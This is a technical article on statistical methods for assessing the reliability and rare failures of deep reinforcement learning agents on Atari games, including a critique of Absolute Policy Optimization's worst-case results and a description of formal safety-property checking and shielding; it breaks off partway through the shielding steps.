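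The result also depends on how often the tester evaluates the agent. If the tester runs only evaluations 2, 4, 6 and 8, the recorded scores for Run B are 20, 40, 40 and 40, which don't show the drop. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing drawdowns only between experiments with the same evaluation frequency.

Better agents' scores can usually fall by more points, so Chan and colleagues divide each measure by a typical level of performance. For training, they use the distance from the starting score to the 95th percentile. For a finished policy, they normally use the median score. The median works badly in some Atari games. A Pong agent that wins about as many points as it loses has a median near zero, so dividing by it makes even a small spread look very large.

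### Rainbow and implicit quantile networks on 60 games

Chan and colleagues applied these measures to public training records of four algorithms (DQN, C51, IQN and a simplified version of Rainbow) on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. Each run lasted about 200 million frames. To measure the finished policies, they ran the last saved network from each run for 125,000 steps.

They ranked the algorithms on each measure within each game and averaged the ranks over the games. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the runs between two algorithms and recalculated the difference in average rank. Rainbow had a significantly better median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, in some cases significantly. Choosing between them by median score alone would therefore mean picking Rainbow, even though it was less reliable in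 several respects.

The evidence about bad runs is thin, however. With five runs, the estimated CVaR at 5% is the score of the worst run, which usually understates how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. If final scores followed a normal distribution, the worst of five would on average lie 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR at 5% would lie 2.06 below it. Averaging over 60 games makes the ranking steadier but doesn't correct this bias, and ranks don't show how large a difference is. Hugging Face's *rl reliability*, a packaged version of these measures, uses a 5% cutoff by default and warns users who supply fewer than ten runs.

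Single bad episodes are also hard to find in these data. Each point on a training curve averages the episodes in a million frames, or 4.6 hours of play. The finished policies played for only about 2.3 hours each, assuming the usual four frames per step. An agent that survives for half an hour completes four games in that time, whereas one that dies after two minutes completes about 70. There is therefore far less data on the bad episodes of agents that survive longer. All four algorithms also learn action values, so the study doesn't show how policy optimisation methods compare.

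### The scores of finished agents

In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues studied policy optimisation directly, using three methods: PPO, the older A2C, and ACKTR, which limits its updates with a trust region. They trained ten agents with each method on each of five games, and each trained agent then played 100 full games.

PPO's scores on Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible on the game's first level. The researchers recorded 1,000 games, with a mean score of 209.3 and a standard error of 3.2. The standard error describes uncertainty about the mean, and it is small because there were so many games. Multiplying it by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard deviation of about 101 points, which better indicates how much the next game's score might differ from the mean.

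On Q*bert, the scores of individual A2C agents formed two clusters. The mean, 2,425, fell between them and was one of the least likely scores. PPO and ACKTR did not produce this pattern on Q*bert, so the game alone probably doesn't explain it.

Space Invaders scores also had two peaks, but only when Clary and colleagues pooled the scores of all ten agents. This is a different problem. Two methods could each produce a group of agents that together score 0 in half of their games and 100 in the other half. Every agent from the first method might be equally likely to score 0 or 100 in any game, while half of the agents from the second always score 0 and the rest always score 100. The pooled scores would look the same, with a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500.

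$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within runs} + \text{variance of the runs' means}$$

All 2,500 comes from variation within runs for the method with erratic agents, and from differences between runs for the method whose agents are each consistently good or consistently bad. A user of the second method can let each agent play a few games and discard the bad ones, but this check would not make the erratic agents safe. A report should therefore keep each run's scores separate.

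Choosing an agent by its highest score favours erratic agents. Suppose one agent has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30. If both have normally distributed scores and play ten games, their highest scores will average about 115 and 136, so the worse and riskier agent will usually look better. Choosing by the mean is safer, but the chosen agent's measured mean still tends to be too high, as with tuned settings. One remedy Clary and colleagues suggest is to score the chosen agent again on new games, which takes much less computation than training another agent.

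The experiment used versions of the games without sticky actions, so the variation must have come from elsewhere, such as the policies' random choices of action. Sticky actions would add another source of variation, so the exact shapes of these distributions may differ in a test that uses them.

### A hundred training runs of DQN and Rainbow

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used far more data than usual to measure variation between runs. They trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on BattleZone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Each run lasted 50 million steps, with random waits at the start and sticky actions. They measured a run's performance as its average return over either all training episodes or those in the last 500,000 steps.

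Their main measure is the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the runs. To compare games, they divide it by the distance between the game's minimum and maximum returns:

$$\text{normalised range} = \frac{P_{95} - P_5}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

The table gives averages over the five games as percentages of this scale.

| Measure | DQN, full run | Rainbow, full run | DQN, last 500,000 steps | Rainbow, last 500,000 steps |
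|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 28.44 | 63.15 | 31.78 | 81.52 |
| Median | 23.24 | 56.71 | 20.94 | 71.78 |
| 5th percentile | 11.05 | 48.84 | 8.15 | 60.70 |
| 5th-to-95th percentile range | 17.39 | 14.31 | 23.63 | 20.81 |
| Standard deviation | 5.33 | 4.32 | 7.82 | 6.56 |

Over the full run, the range was 17.4% for DQN and 14.3% for Rainbow. Tanaka and Mahmood conclude that Rainbow performs much better but varies about as much, which is true in absolute terms. Relative to the median, however, the range is about 75% for DQN and 25% for Rainbow, so a typical DQN score predicts another run's score much less accurately. These ratios depend on where the scale's zero is, which is another reason to report the percentiles themselves.

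For worst-case performance, the 5th percentile is more useful than either version of the range. Rainbow's 5th percentile is more than four times as high as DQN's over the full run, and even Rainbow's poor runs beat DQN's good ones. Ranking the two algorithms only by spread would not show this.

DQN's performance also seems to have declined late in the run. Its mean was 22.46 over the full run but only 20.96 over the last 500,000 steps. The full run includes the early period before the agent has learned much, so DQN must on average have reached a higher level and then lost some of it. Drawdown would measure that loss, which the spread of final scores doesn't show.

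The percentile range can miss failures. If four runs in 100 fail completely, the 5th percentile hardly changes. If all 100 fail in the same way, the range is close to zero, which wrongly suggests that the algorithm is reliable. Tanaka and Mahmood addressed the second problem in their main comparison of robot-control algorithms by leaving out tasks on which any algorithm's 95th percentile was very low. The size of a range also depends on the scale used. A range of 10% corresponds to about 0.15 in human-normalised score on BattleZone but 1.2 on Double Dunk.

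They trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated robot tasks, but did not test policy optimisation on Atari. On the 21 tasks in their main comparison, PPO's normalised range averaged 29%, compared with 12% for TD-MPC, a method that plans with a learned model. Adding normalisation layers to PPO's networks generally narrowed its range or improved its performance. The PPO agents that collapsed on Atari in Moalla and colleagues' experiments had no such layers, so adding them is an obvious remedy to test.

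### Standard errors and standard deviations

Many papers show a mean with a shaded band that readers can mistake for the spread between runs. The band is often a standard error or a confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average, as do the bootstrap intervals for aggregate scores. Standard errors and confidence intervals shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows, but the spread between runs doesn't. With 100 runs, DQN's standard error in the table above would be about 0.5, although the middle 90% of its runs covered 17.4.

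The standard deviation measures spread, but Tanaka and Mahmood argue that it can hide failures when the distribution isn't normal. In their PPO and SAC experiments on robot tasks, only about 32% of the distributions passed a test for normality. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and all of these fell more than one standard deviation from the mean.

Suppose 70% of runs score 1 and 30% score 0. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 0.24 to 1.16. It excludes every failed run and includes impossible scores. With two clusters like these, the band excludes the failures whenever they make up less than half of the runs.

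On the five Atari games, however, the standard deviation would have described the average spread accurately. The middle 90% of a normal distribution covers 3.29 standard deviations. Multiplying the standard deviations by 3.29 gives 17.5 for DQN and 14.2 for Rainbow over the full run, almost exactly the ranges that Tanaka and Mahmood measured. Their argument against the standard deviation therefore depends on the robot tasks. It is still a good reason to use percentiles, since a tester can't know in advance whether a new method will produce a cluster of failures.

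A mean learning curve can mislead in the same way. If some runs learn early and others never learn, the average rises smoothly and matches none of the runs. Tanaka and Mahmood instead draw every run faintly and highlight those with the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile performance. This also works with five runs, although the highlighted extremes are then the best and worst runs.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend tolerance intervals, which account for the number of runs. A tolerance interval contains a stated share of all possible runs, such as 90%, with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Without assumptions about the distribution, even the range from the lowest to the highest run meets that standard only with at least 46 runs. The range of five runs would contain 90% of possible runs only about 8% of the time. Tanaka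 and Mahmood reasonably find tolerance intervals harder to interpret than percentiles, but a percentile alone doesn't show how uncertain an estimate from a handful of runs is.

### How many episodes reveal a rare failure

A small sample of training runs can look consistent because it happens to contain no failures. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, about 5% of runs ended with very low performance. At that rate, a sample of ten runs contains no such failures about 60% of the time. In one such sample, the average was too high, the variation was too low, and several standard confidence intervals missed the true mean. On this task, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 were enough for an accurate mean.

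*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, contains a similar case. On two of its eight tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 runs than with three. The first three runs had happened to give similar results, and the next 17 gave different ones.

The chance of missing rare failures is easy to calculate. If each episode independently has a probability q of landing in the worst fraction of outcomes, then

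$$P(\text{all } n \text{ episodes miss it}) = (1-q)^n$$

With 30 episodes and q = 0.05, this probability is 0.95 to the power 30, or 21%. It first drops below 5% at 59 episodes. Nuclear engineers use the same calculation, known as Wilks' formula, when they can take only a few measurements. Blatman, Delage and colleagues apply it to contaminated buildings and equipment in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). They also warn that ordinary estimates of extreme quantiles are very imprecise with fewer than about 100 observations.

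| Episodes | Chance of missing the worst 5% | Chance of missing the worst 1% | Highest plausible failure rate if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 26% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 55% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 299 | almost 0 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.3% |

The lowest score in 59 episodes is a lower probability bound in the sense used earlier. A tester can have 95% confidence that at least 95% of future episodes will score at least that high, but only 70% confidence that at least 98% will. A report should therefore give both the confidence level and the percentage of episodes it applies to.

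The last column of the table is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. It is the failure rate p at which a sample with no failures would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. It is accurate for about 30 episodes or more. Drug regulators rely on this "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, stresses that finding no cases doesn't show that a drug has no side effects. Similarly, an Atari agent that completes 100 episodes without a failure may still fail in about 3% of episodes in the long run. To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 episodes, a tester needs about 3,000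 episodes without a failure.

If failures occur, the tester needs more data for the same claim. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 episodes with no failures, 93 with one or 124 with two. The 95% confidence holds only if the tester chooses one of these plans before starting. If the tester instead planned 59 episodes but would extend the test to 93 if exactly one failed, an agent with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

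Comparing two agents takes even more episodes. If one fails in 5% of episodes and the other in 2.5%, a tester needs about 900 episodes from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 episodes per agent, a tester can detect only very large differences in failure rate.

These calculations assume that the episodes are independent and come from one fixed policy under the same settings. In a game without randomness, 59 identical episodes count as one. The tester must also define failure before looking at the scores, because a threshold set just below the lowest score will always give zero failures. *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2013) likewise recommends fixing a safety limit and counting how many results stay within it. For Atari, the limit could be the average score of random play or a minimum score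 the tester has justified for that game.

### Comparing lowest scores

Researchers sometimes report the lowest score in a sample to show worst-case performance, but this number depends heavily on luck. Pál and Makai simulated 1,000 samples of 59 values from the same distribution. They looked at the highest value in each sample, because high values are the dangerous ones in a reactor, and it ranged from 22 to 132. If someone repeats such a test with a sample of the same size, the new extreme is worse than the old one half the time. Leaving ties aside, this is also true of an Atari agent's lowest score.

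The lowest score also tends to fall as the tester adds episodes, since a new episode can lower the minimum but never raise it. For an agent with normally distributed scores, a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected minimum is:

| Episodes | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6 |
| 30 | 79.6 |
| 100 | 74.9 |
| 1,000 | 67.6 |

Suppose one of two identical agents plays 10 episodes and the other plays 100. The lowest of all 110 scores is equally likely to come from any episode, so about 91% of the time the agent that played 100 will have the lower minimum and look less safe only because it played more episodes.

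Giving every agent the same number of frames can accidentally produce unequal samples, because agents that survive longer play fewer episodes. A smaller sample tends to have a higher minimum, so this favours those agents. The tester can fix the number of episodes in advance, or draw many random subsets of the larger sample, each the size of the smaller one, and average their minima. Comparing a quantile such as the 5th percentile is usually better, because it settles towards a fixed value as the sample grows. CVaR does too, but it needs enough episodes in the tail. At 5%, it averages only five scores from a sample of 100 and 50 from a sample of 1,000.

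The absolute minimum is still worth reporting, together with the number of episodes and preferably a recording of the worst one. The minimum shows that a failure of that size can happen, but ruling out a worse one would require an exhaustive search of the agent's possible games.

### More runs or more episodes

More episodes give better evidence about one finished policy, but evidence about a training method depends mainly on the number of training runs. Counting episodes as if they were separate runs can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose one training run in 20 produces an agent that always fails, and the rest produce agents that never fail. If a researcher trains ten agents and lets each play 100 episodes, there is a 60% chance that all 1,000 episodes succeed. The researcher could then use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 0.3%, but the true rate for an agent from a new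 training run is 5%. The estimate is wrong because the 1,000 episodes come from only ten runs, so they are not independent evidence about the method.

The upper limits in the table also apply to training runs. Five successful runs are compatible with a method that fails up to 45% of the time, and 20 with one that fails up to 14%. Most Atari papers therefore don't include enough runs to show that training rarely fails on a particular game. Combining runs from many games helps only if failures are about equally likely in each, but the PPO collapses described earlier occurred in only some games.

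Testing a finished policy takes far fewer frames than repeating the training. Even if every episode lasts 30 minutes, 59 episodes take 6.4 million frames, about 3% of a traditional training run of 200 million, and 299 episodes take about 16%. Running the training 59 times on one game takes 11.8 billion frames. A sensible minimum for a claim about finished policies is to test each one on 100 episodes, and the one intended for use on several hundred. Any remaining computation should go into more training runs.

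## How to read the worst-case scores of Absolute Policy Optimization

At the end of training, Absolute Policy Optimization (APO) had the highest worst-case score in 27 of 62 Atari games, ahead of PPO with 20, TRPO with 10 and A2C with 3. These counts are fairly good evidence that APO improved on TRPO under the test conditions, but weak evidence that it beat PPO. They show very little about rare failures, partly because every episode stopped after about a minute of play.

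### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues trained all four methods on the "v5" versions of the games. The agents read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. Each policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and fewer than 14,000 weights in total. A separate network of similar size estimated the value of each state.

Each training run lasted 500 epochs of 30,000 steps, or 15 million steps in total. The agent followed a fixed policy during each epoch, and the method then used that epoch's steps to update the policy. The paper doesn't give the frame skip, but the Farama Foundation lists four frames per step as the default for "v5". If the code keeps that default, a run covers 60 million frames, or 30% of the traditional 200 million.

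Each episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, which is 4,000 frames or 67 seconds of play (83 seconds with the five frames per step in the older documentation). A game of Freeway lasts a little over two minutes, so these agents played only about the first half.

The published settings include k = 7, the weight on the variance in APO's lower bound. An earlier version of the paper lists k = 10 but applies it to only two thirds of the objective. That is equivalent to a k of about 6.7, so the two versions describe nearly the same method.

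### Could the lead be luck?

The table shows the number of games in which each method scored highest. The last column covers only the games that APO or PPO won, and gives the chance of a split between them at least that uneven if a coin toss had decided each game.

| Measure | APO | PPO | TRPO | A2C | Ties | Chance of such a gap between APO and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, all epochs | 26 | 22 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
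| Mean reward, last 100 epochs | 29 | 17 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 10% |
| Worst reward, all epochs | 26 | 24 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 89% |
| Worst reward, last 100 epochs | 27 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 38% |

Coin tosses would produce a gap as large as 27 to 20 more than a third of the time. Even the 29 to 17 lead in mean reward at the end of training could plausibly be luck.

The comparison with TRPO is much clearer, since a split of 27 to 10 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. It is also more informative, because TRPO is the special case of APO with k = 0, and the two methods used the same networks and the same limit on KL divergence in this experiment. Any difference between them should therefore come mostly from the variance penalty and the settings that go with it.

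The counts don't show how APO compared with PPO in the 15 games that another method won or that ended in a tie. APO may have beaten PPO in any number of those games, so its total against PPO alone could be anywhere from 27 to 42 out of 62. APO would need at least 40 wins to reach the usual 5% significance level, which means beating PPO in at least 13 of those 15 games.

APO's lead over PPO is smaller for worst reward than for mean reward, both at the end of training and over the whole run. This is surprising for a method designed to raise a lower bound on the return. The difference between the two leads is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that APO neglects bad episodes. But an agent that scores higher on average will usually score higher in its bad episodes too, so APO's lead in worst reward may only reflect its higher mean. To show a separate effect on bad episodes, an experimenter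 would have to report how far the worst scores fall below the mean for each method.

### What "worst reward" measures

Zhao and colleagues call the measure the "average worst reward per episode" and don't define it further. According to the instructions for their code, they plot worst performance from a logged quantity named MinEpRet. The code runs inside *GUARD*, Intelligent Control Lab's library of safe reinforcement learning methods and robot tasks, which draws partly on OpenAI's teaching library Spinning Up. Spinning Up's logger can track the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of a quantity over each epoch. MinEpRet is therefore almost certainly the lowest return of any episode in an epoch, and the reported figure is the average of these minima over the last 100 epochs, or over all 500.

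This measure draws on far more episodes than most Atari papers use. Each epoch contains at least 30 from a single policy, so the last 100 epochs contain at least 3,000. But the lowest of 30 scores is not very rare, since on average about 3% of the policy's episodes would score even lower. Averaging over epochs can also hide a very low score in one of them. If the lowest score is 50 in 99 epochs and 0 in the other, the reported worst reward is 49.5.

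The number of episodes in an epoch also depends on how long the agent survives. An agent that always reaches the limit of 1,000 steps plays 30 episodes per epoch, while one that lasts 250 steps plays 120. Larger samples tend to have lower minima, so the agent with shorter episodes will look worse even if its scores are equally good. In games where survival earns points, this probably exaggerates the lead of whichever method is already better.

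The limit on episode length reduces this problem, because agents that all survive for a minute play the same number of episodes, but it also excludes every failure later in the game. An agent that makes a fatal mistake once every ten minutes on average would survive a 67-second episode about 89% of the time. Many Atari games get harder as they go on, so a method could have excellent worst scores in this test and still fail regularly in full games.

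### What a win count leaves out

A win count ignores the size of each difference, so one lucky epoch can decide the winner in a game where agents rarely score. Suppose one method's lowest score is 0 in all 100 epochs, and another's is 0 in 99 epochs and 10 in one. The second method gets the win because its average worst reward is 0.1 instead of 0.

An agent can also get the better worst-case score by avoiding play. In Tennis, an agent that never serves would have a higher worst reward than one that wins most of its episodes but has a negative score in one of them.

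The losses matter even more for a claim about reliability. APO failed to come first in 35 games. It is a dependable method if it was a close second in all of them, but not if its worst scores collapsed in five. Zhao and colleagues plot the worst reward during training for all 62 games, and these plots are more useful than the counts for finding large failures.

Zhao and colleagues also don't state how many training runs they used for the Atari scores, though they mention five random seeds in their comparison of computing time. The code doesn't show the number either, because the user enters a seed for each run. The number of runs greatly affects how reliable a win count is. If APO's true average in some game were higher than PPO's by half the standard deviation between runs, APO would win that game 64% of the time with one run per method and 79% of the time with five. With only one run per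 method in each game, many of the 62 winners could change if somebody repeated the experiment.

### Scores relative to TRPO

Zhao and colleagues also report the size of APO's advantage, but only for mean reward. They rescale each score so that random play is 0 and TRPO is 100%:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{TRPO} - \text{random}}$$

This formula ranks the two methods in the wrong order when both do worse than random play. Suppose random play scores 100, TRPO scores 60 and APO scores 80. APO is better than TRPO, but the formula gives it −20 divided by −40, or 50%. Zhao and colleagues therefore invert the fraction in such cases, which gives APO 200%.

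The order is now right, but the sizes are still wrong. The table shows what happens as an agent's score rises towards the random-play score and then passes it, while TRPO's score stays at 60.

| Agent's score | Agent minus random | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −40 | 100% |
| 80 | −20 | 200% |
| 99 | −1 | 4,000% |
| 101 | 1 | −2.5% |

An agent almost as good as random play gets an enormous score, and one slightly better than random play gets a negative score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is still incorrect in the second case, but report that this case never arose in their Atari results. This implies that in any game where TRPO did worse than random play, no other method, including APO, did better than random play. Anyone making a claim about worst-case performance should name any such games.

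A small denominator inflates normalised scores even when every method beats random play. If TRPO beats it by one point and APO by ten, APO's normalised score is 1,000%. Zhao and colleagues stack the scores from all 62 games in one bar chart, so a few games in which TRPO learned almost nothing can account for much of a bar's height. TRPO's scores also come from the same experiment, so an unlucky TRPO run raises the normalised scores of all the other methods in that game. Human-normalised scores don't have this second problem, because their reference values are fixed.

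### How strong was the variance penalty?

Two of APO's settings have no equivalent in the other methods. One, named omega1 in the code, multiplies the part of the variance bound that depends on squared advantages. The other is H, the limit on how much an advantage can change. Zhao and colleagues tried five values of each, from 0.001 to 0.01, which makes 25 combinations.

In the theorem, the first setting is not free. It equals

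$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50$$

The largest value in the search, 0.01, is about 5,000 times smaller, so for this part of the variance k = 7 has the same effect as a k of 0.0014 or less. The penalty may be so weak in games with small rewards, such as Freeway, that APO is almost the same as TRPO. It can still matter when rewards are large, because an advantage of 100 points has a square of 10,000. Logging the sizes of the penalty and the ordinary objective in each game would be an easy way to check this.

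The values of H are also very small. Rewards in Atari games are normally whole points, so a change to the policy can easily alter an advantage by more than 0.01. When that happens, the program's objective is not a lower bound on B.

The search may also have given APO an unfair advantage. The instructions don't specify whether Zhao and colleagues chose one combination of settings for all the games or a different one for each. If they chose separately for each game, APO had 25 chances to get a good score on each. Noise alone would make the best of 25 equally good combinations score about two standard deviations too high on average, which could account for some of APO's lead, including its lead over TRPO.

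For the rival methods, Zhao and colleagues took the method-specific settings from the original papers and kept the shared settings the same. The original TRPO and PPO experiments on Atari used screen images, so their settings may not suit agents that read memory. PPO could also make up to 80 policy updates on each batch of data. This may have hurt it, since more passes over each batch made PPO collapse sooner in Moalla and colleagues' experiments. However, PPO's KL-divergence target probably often stopped the updates before they reached 80.

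The only experiment that varied k directly was run only on Riverraid, where a moderate value worked best. The effect of k depends on the size of the rewards, so the best value for Riverraid may be a poor choice for Pong. The win counts against TRPO are better evidence for the variance penalty because they cover all 62 games.

### Why the robot results look stronger

Zhao and colleagues ran the same comparison on 12 robot tasks from GUARD, in which simulated robots reach goals, push a ball or chase moving targets. APO had the highest worst reward in a larger share of these tasks than of the Atari games.

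| Measure | APO | PPO | TRPO | A2C | APO's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, all epochs | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| Robots, last 20 epochs | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Atari, all epochs | 26 | 24 | 7 | 3 | 42% |
| Atari, last 100 epochs | 27 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 44% |

The robot results are not conclusive either, because there are so few tasks. A split of 8 to 2 between APO and PPO would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

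If the difference between robots and Atari is real, the size of the rewards is a likely reason. In all three types of robot task, the agent earns a small reward for moving closer to its target and one point for reaching it, so a given penalty has roughly the same effect in every task. In Atari, the same penalty can be negligible in one game and dominant in another. Automatically adjusting the penalty to the scale of each game's scores might improve APO's Atari results, though Zhao and colleagues don't report trying this.

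Minima are also easier to compare fairly on the robot tasks. When a robot reaches its goal, a new goal appears elsewhere and the episode continues, so most episodes probably run to the limit of 1,000 steps, which gives every method about 30 episodes per epoch.

However, the same research group developed both APO and GUARD, so GUARD's robot tasks are not an independent test of APO, as the Atari games are. That is no reason to distrust the robot results. But the Atari games test whether APO works outside its developers' own benchmark, and its advantage there was smaller.

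### Replications and successors

No independent replication of APO's Atari results appears to exist as of December 2026. A replication would be practical because the code is public and can train an agent on a chosen game with one command. Each run also needs little compute by Atari standards, thanks to the small networks and memory input. The code includes a version of Proximal Absolute Policy Optimization that runs on Atari, but Zhao and colleagues published results for that variant only on robots.

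*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, a later paper from the same group, extends the idea by adding safety constraints. It uses the GUARD robot tasks and provides no new evidence about Atari. Explicit constraints make sense for safety research because the robot tasks can record contact with a hazard separately from reward. The paper's code also has two critical settings that the user must tune, one of which is again the constant for the starting states.

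*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the trust region by replacing TRPO's limit on KL divergence with a limit on the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action. The best policy under this limit has an exact formula, and the paper shows that PPO's clipped objective pushes the policy approximately towards this optimum. The paper's new method, Bounded Policy Optimization, minimises the distance to the optimum directly, giving more weight to actions with large advantages. This may make PPO-style updates more principled, but the objective doesn't penalise variance, so a good result for this method would not support APO's approach to worst-case returns.

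### Measurements that would strengthen the claim

The most useful addition would be to freeze each final policy and let it play 100 full games, with a limit of 30 minutes per game instead of 67 seconds. Even if every game reached that limit, this would take only 10.8 million frames per policy, or 18% of the frames used to train it. Every method would then have the same number of games, and failures late in a game would count. An experimenter could report the mean, 5th percentile, CVaR at 5% and lowest score for each Atari game.

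The methods need more training runs, at least on some games. Training APO, TRPO and PPO ten times each on ten games would take 300 runs, compared with 248 for training all four methods once on 62 games. The ten games should include some with small rewards, some with large ones, and some in which APO did badly the first time. For each game, reporting an interval for the difference between APO and PPO would be more informative than naming a winner.

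Every method should get the same number of tuning attempts, on games not used in the final comparison. To test whether any improvement comes from the variance penalty, the experimenter could then run APO on the ten games with several values of k, including zero, while keeping the other settings fixed. If the penalty works as intended, a larger k should narrow the gap between the mean and the 5th percentile, even in games where it lowers the mean.

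## Checking what an agent must never do

To check a rule such as "never overheat the gun", a tester can write it as a small program and run it on every state the agent reaches from a fixed list of starting positions. This gives a definite answer for those positions, whereas scores and sampled episodes cannot prove that the agent always obeys the rule. The check is practical in Atari because the games are deterministic unless the experimenter adds randomness.

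### Turning a rule into a program

The program is a labelling function that takes the history of play up to a given frame and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Giacobbe and Kroening found it hard to define even simple properties from the console's memory, so their functions use the agent's actions, the screen, the rewards and the life counter.

Some functions need only a few lines of code. The function for "never lose a life" returns "unsafe" whenever the life counter drops. In Boxing, a fighter loses by knockout after taking 100 hits, so the function adds up the lost points and returns "unsafe" at −100.

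Assault is harder to check. The player shoots at alien ships and loses a life either when the gun overheats from firing too often or when an alien's laser hits, so the life counter alone doesn't show whether the gun overheated. But the game displays a heat bar at the lower right of the screen, and a function can detect overheating from the colours of the pixels there.

In Freeway, the player loses neither a life nor a point in a collision, so the labelling function has to detect collisions by tracking the chicken and the cars on the screen. The tester must also decide what counts as one collision. If contact lasts for many frames and the function labels each frame separately, one collision can be counted as dozens of violations. This greatly affects the violation count, but not whether the agent satisfies the property.

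Functions that read the screen take the most work, and Giacobbe and Kroening warn that they are the most prone to mistakes. A sensible precaution is to test them on recordings in which a person breaks the rule on purpose, and on some near misses.

A single frame isn't enough to check some rules. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. To check this rule, the function needs a counter that starts at the pickup.

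### Checking every start

With the labelling function ready, the exact check has four steps:

1. Freeze the agent and make it always take the action it ranks highest.
2. List the starting states. Giacobbe and Kroening used 30, which they produced by doing nothing for 0 to 29 steps before the agent took over.
3. Play from each start to the end of the episode and label every state along the way.
4. Accept the property only if none of the 30 games contains an unsafe state.

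Nothing is random after the start, so each start leads to exactly one game. If the agent plays from each of 30 listed starts without breaking the rule, this proves that it obeys the rule from those starts. If the 30 episodes were instead drawn at random, the same result would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The proof omits one of the standard starts, since random no-op starts usually allow waits of up to 30 steps. It also doesn't cover violations after five minutes, the maximum episode length. Giacobbe and Kroening discuss sticky actions, random frame skips and starts from human play, but report results only for the no-op starts. The emulator can fill the console's memory with random values at the start, using a seed from the computer's clock, so a tester should fix that seed.

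The exact check also does not cover policies that choose actions at random, which matters for policy optimisation because PPO agents normally sample their actions. To apply the check, the tester must make the agent always take its most probable action, and the result then applies only to that version of the agent.

Sticky actions would quickly make the check impossible. At four frames per action, a change of action can take effect immediately, one, two or three frames late, or not at all before the next decision. Each change therefore has five possible outcomes, and ten changes can lead to up to 9.8 million different games. A tester could still check every outcome over a fraction of a second from selected dangerous positions, but a claim about whole games with sticky actions has to rely on sampling.

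### What the agents got wrong

The 43 properties cover 31 games according to the paper's introduction, but 30 according to the section that describes them. Giacobbe and Kroening tested seven trained agents of five kinds: A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow. Only A3C optimises a policy directly, while the others learn the values of actions.

All seven agents violated the same 24 of the 43 properties in at least one game. They all satisfied another four and differed on the remaining 15. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, the agent satisfied the property in 72, or 24%. IQN had the highest number of safe games, followed by A3C, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time.

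In most combinations, either all 30 games were safe or none were. Giacobbe and Kroening take this as a sign that the properties are insensitive to random noise. But no-op starts add very little noise, and none in Freeway, so 30 starts there may be little more than one test.

Two groups of properties help explain the failures. A property is shallow if the agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently at most ten frames (a sixth of a second) earlier. Avoiding overheating in Assault is shallow, because the agent can always do so by not firing. Staying in bounds in Double Dunk, a basketball game, is also shallow. A property is minimal if an agent must satisfy it to score even 10% of the human reference. In Bowling, hitting at least one pin is minimal but not shallow, because the throw happens hundreds of frames before the ball misses.

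Agents did well on minimal properties: three of the four properties that every agent satisfied were minimal. This makes sense, because an agent that violates a minimal property scores almost nothing, so training corrects it. At least one agent violated three of the shallow properties, though these should be even easier to satisfy, and every agent overheated the gun in Assault. Across the experiments, agents with higher rewards tended to have more safe games (a correlation of 0.69), but a high reward didn't guarantee that an agent followed even the simplest rules.

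### Looking ahead before each action

A shield checks an agent's action before the game receives it and replaces the action if it leads to an unsafe state. Giacobbe and Kroening built one that uses the emulator to look a fixed number of steps ahead. For example, if the gun in Assault is one shot from overheating and the agent chooses to fire, the shield would replace that action.

1. The shield saves the emulator's state, fires, and lets the agent continue for the chosen number of steps. If every state is safe, the agent may fire.
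2. Here the gun overheats, so the shield restores the saved state and tries other sequences of actions. It labels an action safe if at least one continuation avoids every unsafe state.
3. It picks the safe action that the agent ranks highest, perhaps moving left without firing.
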